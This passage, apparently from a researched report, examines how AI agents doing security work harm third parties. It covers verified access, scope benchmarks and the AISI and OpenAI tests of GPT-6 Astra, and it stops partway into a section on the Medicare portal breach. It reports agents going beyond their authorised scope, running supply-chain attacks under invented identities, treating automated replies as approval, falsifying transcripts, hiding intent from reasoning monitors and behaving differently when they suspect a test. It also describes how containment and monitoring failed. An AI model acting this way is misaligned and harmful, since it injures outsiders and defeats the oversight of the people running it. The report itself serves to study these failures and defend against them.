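Even a toy server set up for hacking practice can belong to a stranger. The Modal customer's application that agents hijacked on their way to Hugging Face was itself part of a hacking test, so an agent judging by appearances could have classed it as green. The green class should therefore also require that the user controls the server or that its owner has invited attacks.

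The company site is the most important of the three because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, most security work falls into the yellow class. Of the four kinds of organisation that GTG-1002 targeted, only government agencies are clearly red. Technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers are yellow, even though an attack on a chemical plant could injure people. GTG-1002 apparently pretended to be testing its targets but never claimed they were fake, so inspecting them first would not have exposed it.

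### Giving verified users fewer restrictions

A developer can instead find out more about the user. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 7 August 2026 its Daybreak programme began offering two levels of access, Blue and Red, to "approved defenders" working in explicitly authorised engagements. (These names are unrelated to the colours that Jones and colleagues use.) For most defensive work, OpenAI recommends starting with Blue, which includes general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

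According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, the company can also make the model refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Both measures change $q$. Approved defenders are more likely to be honest than the average user, so the model can reasonably help them with more dangerous work. It should be more cautious with flagged users, who are less likely to be honest. The potential harm has also grown since GTG-1002. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

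A check on identity and employment would have tested what GTG-1002 claimed about itself. A state-backed group might still get access by using a real company or stealing an approved user's account, but either takes far more effort than typing a false claim into a prompt. Approval also gives a security company something to lose, because the developer knows whom to hold responsible for an attack.

However, approving a person does not establish which systems they may test. An approved tester may mistype an address or hold a grudge against a former employer, and would then be using a model with fewer restrictions than usual against the victim. A developer could reduce this risk by asking for proof that the tester controls each target before lifting the restrictions. For example, the tester could be asked to publish a verification code on the target's website, which GTG-1002 probably could not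 have done before breaking into its victims' systems.

Verified access and the colour scheme protect different people. Under the colour scheme, a hospital's patients have the same protection from every user, approved or not. Customers of an ordinary company depend on the agent's judgement, and verified access protects them better by keeping the strongest tools away from unapproved users. Verified access may also help the company's own testers find weaknesses first, though large companies will probably get this benefit sooner than small ones, because a freelancer testing a village shop may struggle to get approval.

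The two approaches would work better together. A hospital could get an exception to the red rule if the developer had verified both the tester and the hospital's consent. For yellow targets, a developer could require proof of control from anyone who wanted more than general advice. This would inconvenience honest testers, but much less than a flat refusal would.

### When anyone can download the model

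All of these controls depend on the developer or another company running the model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams to run and customise on their own infrastructure, according to its release notes. Whoever runs a model this way decides which safeguards to add, and the developer can't monitor requests or ban accounts. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but a user who can retrain it can weaken them.

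GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, and Claude was the part of its operation that Anthropic could cut off. Anthropic found the campaign in its own records and then told affected organisations. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer would have seen the requests, and those organisations would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

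Downloadable models also affect how much a refusal achieves, because $H$ counts only the harm that a model's help *adds*. If an attacker can get equally good help from a downloaded model, a hosted model's refusal prevents little harm but still turns away honest testers. So the better downloadable models become, the stronger the case for giving defenders generous access to hosted ones. This does not apply to attacks that only the best hosted models can carry out, where a refusal may still stop the attacker.

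Anthropic makes a related argument to justify developing such models at all, which is that the abilities GTG-1002 exploited are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. The argument is persuasive for organisations with security staff who can use the tools, but it offers little to the chemistry teacher with a wiki. If someone attacked the wiki with a downloaded model, the teacher would depend mostly on whatever defences the site's hosting company provides.

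## How reliably do models stay within their scope?

Even when its user is honest, an agent can harm third parties by going beyond what the user allowed. To measure how often agents do this, researchers give them a task with a stated or implied limit, add pressure to cross it, and have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether they did. For the furniture retailer, the agent would be limited to the web shop. The pressure could be a database that the agent cannot get into, with a password for the delivery company's server in the shop's files. The judge would read the record of the run to see whether the agent used the password.

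The results depend on the test's design as well as on the model. An agent with an easy task has little reason to leave its scope, and a judge with a short list of forbidden actions misses any that are not on it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that an agent took to achieve its goal, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6% of tests. That definition includes breaking into a stranger's server, but also breaking test rules that protect nobody outside the test, so the figure is only a rough guide to the risk for third parties.

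### A benchmark built from real cases

Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench in October 2026. It covers everyday work rather than hacking. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond the instructions of a user who meant no harm. The cases came from forums and social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into an authorisation contract, which listed forbidden actions for the judge to check, and then built a working simulation with invented files, accounts and services.

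Another 242 tasks are variants of existing ones, each with one feature changed, such as the setting (from travel to healthcare), whether overstepping would do direct harm, or the source of pressure. Of the 14 kinds of pressure, 12 are ordinary, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The other two are malicious: planted text instructing the agent to overstep, and a forged document granting it permission.

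The simulation does not block the forbidden action, but every task can be finished without it. An impossible task therefore cannot explain a violation, whereas in ExploitGym it could. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any request to go out of scope.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks, running each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs. A person checked 100 of its verdicts on overstepping and agreed with 97.

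The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate varied from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Every task derives from a case in which some agent had already failed, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Even on these tasks, the agents may have overstepped more often than the rates show, because the judge checked only for the actions listed in each contract.

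Agents overstepped their scope almost exactly as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as they did overall. Reasoning effort also made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes overstepped without completing the task. In one run, it was supposed to find a target figure in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and eventually ran out of steps.

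The benchmark also includes 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping would cause direct harm in one task but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would cause harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. The harms include losses to the user as well as harm to other people, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether agents avoid harming third parties. But it gives little reason to expect that the risk of hurting someone will keep an agent within its scope.

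Across 87 matched pairs, agents went outside their scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, compared with 17.6% of runs with malicious planted instructions. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, but that training may help less when the permitted route is merely inconvenient.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not explain the difference, because a model cautious enough to ask may also be cautious in other ways. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, whereas real users may be asleep or may approve a request without reading it properly.

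### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra resembles the July incidents more closely. AISI based it on cases like the one in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model receives a hard hacking challenge on which earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the results of everything the model does, so it cannot reach anything real. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers.

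Astra sometimes attacked simulated software projects unrelated to its challenge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, describes how Astra invented identities, made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, and then made malicious ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) cites a higher figure from AISI's own report, published on 28 September.

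| Source | What the figure counts | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Samples in which Astra took malicious actions outside its scope | No mention of whether the internet was in scope | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| OpenAI | The same behaviour | Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Help Net Security | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | Before AISI tightened the wording | Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none |

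AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card, so the 12% and 29.2% figures probably come from different sets of scenarios or different settings and are not estimates of the same rate. The stricter definition cannot explain the gap, because completed attacks are only some of the malicious actions that OpenAI describes and so should be rarer, not more common.

Clearer instructions reduced the behaviour about thirtyfold in the system card's figures, which supports putting the limits in writing. They had less effect on a subset of scenarios in AISI's own report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), where Astra still took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 samples (about 8%) after AISI had ruled out internet access. In AISI's tests, Astra often reasoned about the scope of the exercise and then went beyond it.

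According to the system card, Astra also tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It is unclear from the card whether the 27% is a share of all cases or only of those in which Astra asked. Help Net Security reports that the automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

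Asking for permission is better than not asking, but it protects outsiders only if someone is there to refuse. In AuthorizationBench, a simulated user always refused. An operator who leaves agents running overnight with an automatic reply creates conditions much closer to those of AISI's test. Even real approval from the user would not have extended to somebody else's software.

### OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better

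OpenAI says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of its evidence comes from 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models generate a new one, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

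Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. That is a bad sign for third parties, because agents used credentials they found to get into several outside systems in 2026.

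Some of Astra's measured improvement over Sol may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI identified misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and it found separately that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Missed misbehaviour probably does not account for the whole gap, since OpenAI's evaluations indicate that a monitor can catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

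In another test, OpenAI took some of the most difficult ExploitGym problems and planted an extra flag in infrastructure outside the assigned target, where an agent could get it only by breaking in. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a similar comparison from OpenAI's launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Astra was less careful in a lower-stakes test with barriers such as a denial of access, looking for a way round them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

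### Why the results differ

The results of the Codex simulation and AISI's test can both be right because Astra was given very different work in each. A request to fix duplicate notifications gives an agent little reason to attack a third party. In AISI's test, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and Astra had what looked like an open connection. The Codex simulation also covered only the last turn of each task, while a supply-chain attack takes many steps.

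OpenAI ran the Codex simulation with the product's usual software and instructions, whereas AISI had disabled the classifiers that might have stopped an attack. AISI counted actions against outsiders who had not agreed to them, while OpenAI counted anything serious enough to upset the user, including damage to the user's own systems. Because of these differences, the ratio of the two rates is meaningless.

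None of this explains why, on hard hacking tasks, Sol overstepped in the honeypot test but Astra overstepped more in AISI's. Ability may be part of the reason, because completing a supply-chain attack takes skill. In a December test on a hardened simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Sol may have been prone to attack the simulated projects but unable to complete the attacks. But AISI found that Astra took more unsanctioned actions overall, not only more successful ones, so ability is unlikely to be the full explanation.

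Astra's training may also have generalised only narrowly. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and OpenAI designed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether the training carried over to unfamiliar infrastructure. It apparently did for the two services that OpenAI had planted. It may be less effective at preventing Astra from deceiving the maintainer of an open-source project, which involves different actions and a different victim. OpenAI cautions that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. The evidence so far suggests that Astra is better behaved than Sol in everyday work, but a software maintainer has good reason to worry more about Astra.

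### Rare events, suspicious agents and permitted harm

A low rate can still mean frequent harm when an operator runs many agents. If an agent oversteps with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of at least one overstep in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At the 0.4% rate given in the system card for AISI's tighter wording, a thousand runs would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one overstep. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. Even if no agent oversteps in $n$ runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which for 500 runs is roughly one overstep in every 170. Both calculations assume that runs are independent, which is not the case when agents share credentials and encouragement.

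Short tests also miss failures that take a long time to develop. AuthorizationBench gives each agent five minutes and at most 35 turns, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted days.

Agents that suspect a test are also harder to assess. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation.

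The direction in which this biases the results is unclear. Tests may be too optimistic if models behave better when they suspect somebody is watching, or too pessimistic if models behave worse because they think their victims are imaginary. But a model that behaves worse for that reason would not be safe in the real world either, because it can mistake a real system for a simulated one. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a real registry after deciding that the registry was simulated.

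OpenAI tried to account for the models suspecting they were being tested by excluding the Codex tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra then had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer before the exclusion. This is mildly reassuring, but the exclusion misses any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

Most of these tests also measure scope from the user's point of view. If a user told an agent to log in to the delivery company's server, AuthorizationBench's method would count the login as authorised. The copies of Claude that spied for GTG-1002 could have scored well on that measure, since they mostly did what their operators wanted. OpenAI's severity scale has a similar gap, because it depends on what a reasonable user would object to. A user may not object to an agent that sends a small website so many permitted requests that the site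 stops working.

AISI's test comes closer to what a third party would want to know, because its simulated maintainers had not agreed to anything. A broader test could apply the two-part rule for scope and check whether everyone an action would foreseeably affect had consented. Its designers would have to simulate those people, such as the neighbours on a shared server and the users of a public registry.

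### Production settings and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with its production prompt and software. This is encouraging, but how many attacks remain depends on the starting rate. If an agent began at the 55.4% that Sol reached in the honeypot test, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 55 attacks in every 10,000 runs. The experiments changed the prompt and the software together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

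Another OpenAI test better isolates the effect of instructions. OpenAI gave models ambiguous tasks in simulated offices, then added a policy on when to get the user's approval. Unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which had less room to improve.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states the company's belief, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may well be true, but the attack happened during an evaluation without those safeguards, so good results in production settings don't show how safe outsiders are during such tests.

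OpenAI did not rely on such settings to make its next model releasable. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, links the decision to concern that existing protections may not be enough for future models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's 60 samples in 499, so either the newer model did worse, or OpenAI had become stricter during a month of further incidents, or both.

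By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Like GPT-6 Astra, it broke into the hardened network in every completed run, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI measured whether the models could break in, not whether they would leave other people's systems alone. But a model that goes outside its scope no more often than its predecessor can still do more damage if its attacks succeed more often and cost less to run.

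## What keeps an agent's actions off systems outside its scope?

Containment has to protect third parties when a model goes outside its scope. After its own incident, AISI wrote that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Operators can limit where an agent connects, which credentials it holds and what it may do without a person's approval. They can also monitor it and stop it. Each of these limits protects some third parties much better than others.

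### Limits on where the agent can connect

The simplest limit is to keep the agent's machine off the internet. In the furniture retailer's test, the agent could then reach only the copy of the shop. This protects the kitchen fitter, the delivery company and anyone who installs packages from a public registry, without anyone having to think of them in advance. It does not protect people whose data is inside the target, or customers who share the target's machine, because the agent has to reach the target to do its job.

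The machine also has to be cut off from any system that is connected to the internet. In July, OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did, and OpenAI concluded that the restriction had been insufficient. Outside experts were more critical. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes the security researcher Martin Boone, who thought the incident looked like human error and expected such an environment to have no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI has since moved close to his position. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes training the company's frontier models with no live internet access and cutting off the whole cluster of computers, not only the individual machine.

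Isolation can also protect an agent's operator without protecting third parties. AISI ran its agents in a sandbox that separated them from the institute's other computers, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had left internet access open, so the sandbox did not protect the software maintainer, whom the agents could reach online.

In Irregular's exercises, the developers believed the machines were isolated, but nobody checked. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asks these organisations to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second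 sandbox. When Anthropic searched its own recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

When a task needs a network connection, the operator can limit the agent to a list of approved addresses, as OpenAI is doing with its research clusters. Such a list would stop the agent from logging in to the delivery company's server, but it does less to protect the users of a site on the list. For example, GitHub hosts projects belonging to many different people. A list that allows GitHub so that agents can download tools may also allow them to send a maintainer malicious code.

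A cache avoids part of this problem by giving the agent stored copies of web pages, so it can read them without contacting the site. This also spares small sites from thousands of requests. OpenAI now limits internet access for its high-risk workloads to a cached service, which it allows only where a specific workflow needs it. But OpenAI was already running a service of this kind in May, when agents with access to it used strangers' credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A cache protects outsiders from tampering only if agents cannot write through it.

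OpenAI also puts two separate network barriers around high-risk agents, in case one fails. If the barriers fail independently, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both fail is

$$p_1 \times p_2.$$

If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. But one mistake may weaken both, and testers deliberately remove some barriers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's commercial safeguards and without monitoring of their reasoning, so Hugging Face's protection depended almost entirely on the agents' isolation.

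### Credentials and human approval

An agent should have its own credentials, which give access only to what its task requires and expire soon after the task ends. If the credentials leak, whoever finds them can do little with them, and investigators can tell which agent used them. This mainly protects people whose systems the operator can already reach, such as its suppliers and other customers of the same host.

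OpenAI had given many separate runs the same credential for its package service, and removed it from new runs in early July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company has since also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds permanently, whether or not it needs them. Anthropic asks testers to keep the access keys for its models outside the agent's environment.

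These measures don't affect credentials that the agent finds. In the retailer's test, the tester can make the agent's own key expire after an hour, but the delivery company's password in the retailer's files may work for years. Only the person or company that issued such a credential can cancel it. This also applied to the exposed credentials of the 14 Hugging Face users, which the agents collected.

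Human approval protects people whom network rules protect poorly, including software maintainers and users of public registries. An operator could require a person to approve anything the agent publishes and any message it sends to an outsider. A competent reviewer could easily have rejected Mythos 5's malicious package or the invented supporters in AISI's incident. But approval fails if the reviewer wants the harm, as GTG-1002's operators did, or approves requests without reading them. It also misses a login to somebody else's server, because the agent doesn't publish anything or contact anyone.

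OpenAI's coding product has an auto-review mode in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. When OpenAI tried this mode on runs from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That would have made a long attack much harder, but a model can publish a package with a single unflagged action.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

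AISI and Anthropic had both tended to discover problems late. AISI's alert came only on the fourth day. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it might learn to evade the classifier.

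In the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system, small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token. Suspicious cases go to a second model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can then review the full history. OpenAI is still assessing whether the first stage catches unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that stage did not flag. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

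The company aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes of being paged.

This rule reverses the default from before the breach. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that in late May an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, a security tool also alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue. They might still have thought they had one, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity,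 so a responder could dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

Together, the two time limits let an agent keep acting for up to an hour after its behaviour first raises concern. Stopping the agents within an hour would have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face, where they took up to 13 hours to spread from one worker to several clusters. An hour could have been too slow for Mythos 5's package, which 15 systems installed in the roughly one hour it was online. The monitor would have had to react earlier, while the model was still trying to open the accounts it needed. Anthropic's approach of blocking first protects outsiders better in such a case, though the tester loses a run if the alarm is false.

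OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted the company's security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

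OpenAI made both estimates in hindsight and published the replay without independent validation. While investigating the incident, it also improved its monitor's ability to catch the types of behaviour involved. If the replay included those improvements, which were not available in July, it partly tested the monitor on an example used to improve it. The estimates also cover only when an alert would have come, and a much earlier alert, on 27 June, did not stop the evaluation.

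A real case in September is better evidence, although it also comes from OpenAI. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The monitors caught the problem even though nobody knew beforehand what they should look for, but only after the isolation had failed.

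Monitoring works less well if a model's written reasoning misrepresents what it is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which such reasoning did not always match a model's motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. A model's honest mistake can also mislead a monitor, as when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that its whole environment was simulated.

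An order to stop an agent has to take effect immediately and on every copy. OpenAI's Control Room system can halt further output from models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so each experiment doesn't need its own off switch. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Stopping the agent protects those it has not yet reached, but it does not remove a package from somebody's computer or make a leaked file private again. The people already affected still need to know what happened, and they need reliable records. The agents in ExploitGym had falsified small parts of some transcripts. OpenAI's proposed training guidelines of 29 September recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models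 safer*. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, and not the models that employees or customers use.

### Realism or isolation?

AISI gave models internet access during tests because human attackers can look up advice and download tools. Without that access, a model may seem less dangerous in a test than it would be in a criminal's hands, and a developer relying on the result might release it with safeguards too weak to protect third parties. Other evaluators commonly gave models internet access too, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models.

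AISI now requires an active justification for internet access, because it had not revisited its earlier judgement about access quickly enough as models improved. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, where agents are told to hack. All its other evaluations already had such controls, so the cyber ranges had the loosest network rules.

An accurate test benefits the public but puts at risk any strangers whose systems the agent reaches. The open-source maintainer had not agreed to take part in the test of Mythos 5, and under the two-part rule for scope, a benefit to the public does not replace that person's consent.

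A sealed range can provide much of the realism of a live connection. An evaluator can copy useful tools and documentation into it beforehand, although an agent may need something that nobody copied. Simulated people and websites, such as those in AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, let an agent attempt deception without deceiving real people, but Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. An evaluator that needs to know whether a model can deceive real maintainers could recruit some who agree to be targets. This costs more than leaving the internet on, but it meets the consent requirement.

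Anthropic has not ruled out internet access altogether. If an outside evaluator needs it for a pre-release model, the company will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. Anthropic has also added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests, because its earlier audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. Anthropic thinks the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release, which is a reason to keep running realistic tests and to assume that the model may do something in them that no one has seen before.

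### Who is answerable for containment?

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI supplied the models, set up the evaluation and ran the research environment, so it is fairly clear that OpenAI should have contained the models. In the AISI and Irregular cases, more than one organization shared the work. AISI decided to allow internet access, but it could switch off the cyber classifiers only because the developers let a trusted testing partner do so. Irregular built the environment for Anthropic's exercises, and the two companies misunderstood each other about its internet connection. If a cloud host supplies the machines, it can disconnect them, but it may not know that an agent is using them to run a hacking test.

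A contract is the obvious place to settle who checks the isolation, who watches the run and who can stop it. After the two outside incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with its testers and how it sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Anthropic has asked its testers to commit to its new practices and has resumed external evaluations on that basis. Neither announcement quotes any contract terms. The developer and the tester could enforce a contractual commitment against each other, but the delivery company, which has signed nothing, normally could not enforce it against either of them.

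Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for engineers, because two parties that both check a connection are less likely to leave it open than two that each rely on the other to check it. It is not an admission of legal liability, and it would not relieve Irregular of its own part in the work.

Outside the contract, only some of the commitments on containment are legally binding.

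| Source | Legally binding? | Who is covered | What it requires or promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | Evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity for the model |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework that the developer must follow |
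| White House accord | No | Six technology companies | Internal controls and outside assessment |
| Changes announced after the incidents | Not by themselves | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | Stronger isolation, monitoring and response |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The provider is the company that puts the model on the market, and the duties don't apply to another company merely because it evaluates or hosts the model. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which could reasonably include agents that attack outside systems, but a break-in at one furniture retailer's supplier may not count as systemic. The cybersecurity duty is also mainly about protecting the model itself, not companies it might attack, such as the delivery company.

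Article 55 is also harder to apply to test models, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although recital 114 refers to measures throughout a model's entire lifecycle. The argument for applying Article 55 is therefore much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than for the internal research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI never intended to release.

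Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, but signing it is voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices align with the code and with the Californian law. This framework depends on the computing thresholds in those laws, whereas the company's older Preparedness Framework does not and includes practices the law does not require. Those extra practices may matter more to a third party, but OpenAI can change them more freely. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a report on a small trade site, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company responsible for EU compliance and OpenAI OpCo LLC as the one responsible for California's requirements.

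California's law covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but only catastrophic ones, in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the known incidents of 2026 appears to have come close. The law could still help indirectly, because a large developer that wrote its 30-minute rule into the framework the law requires would have to follow the rule or change the framework publicly.

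OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. AISI and Irregular did not sign it, so it covers the environments where their incidents took place only to the extent that the developers pass its commitments on.

OpenAI links its new outside assessors to this accord. ITPro reports that the company has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to internal material such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developer and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Such agreements bind the company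 and the assessor, even though the accord is not binding.

The assessors could correct some of OpenAI's claims about itself, including its estimates of how soon its monitors would have reacted in July. But the work ITPro describes mostly covers the models and how well OpenAI monitors them. It does not include inspecting the network around a test, where a simple attempt to connect to an outside address would have revealed the fault in Irregular's environment. ITPro also does not mention that assessors can stop a run.

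## How does a harmed third party find out, and who must tell it?

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that its models broke into during Irregular's exercises. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and they learned of it because Anthropic searched its records and contacted them. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion cannot replace stolen passwords or warn its customers until somebody tells it what happened, so it depends on the developer to look for the intrusion and report it promptly. In the case with the fullest public record, a breach of an Australian government health portal, the first notice came 84 days after the intrusion.

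### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes figures on its use through an online reporting service. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal model on research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

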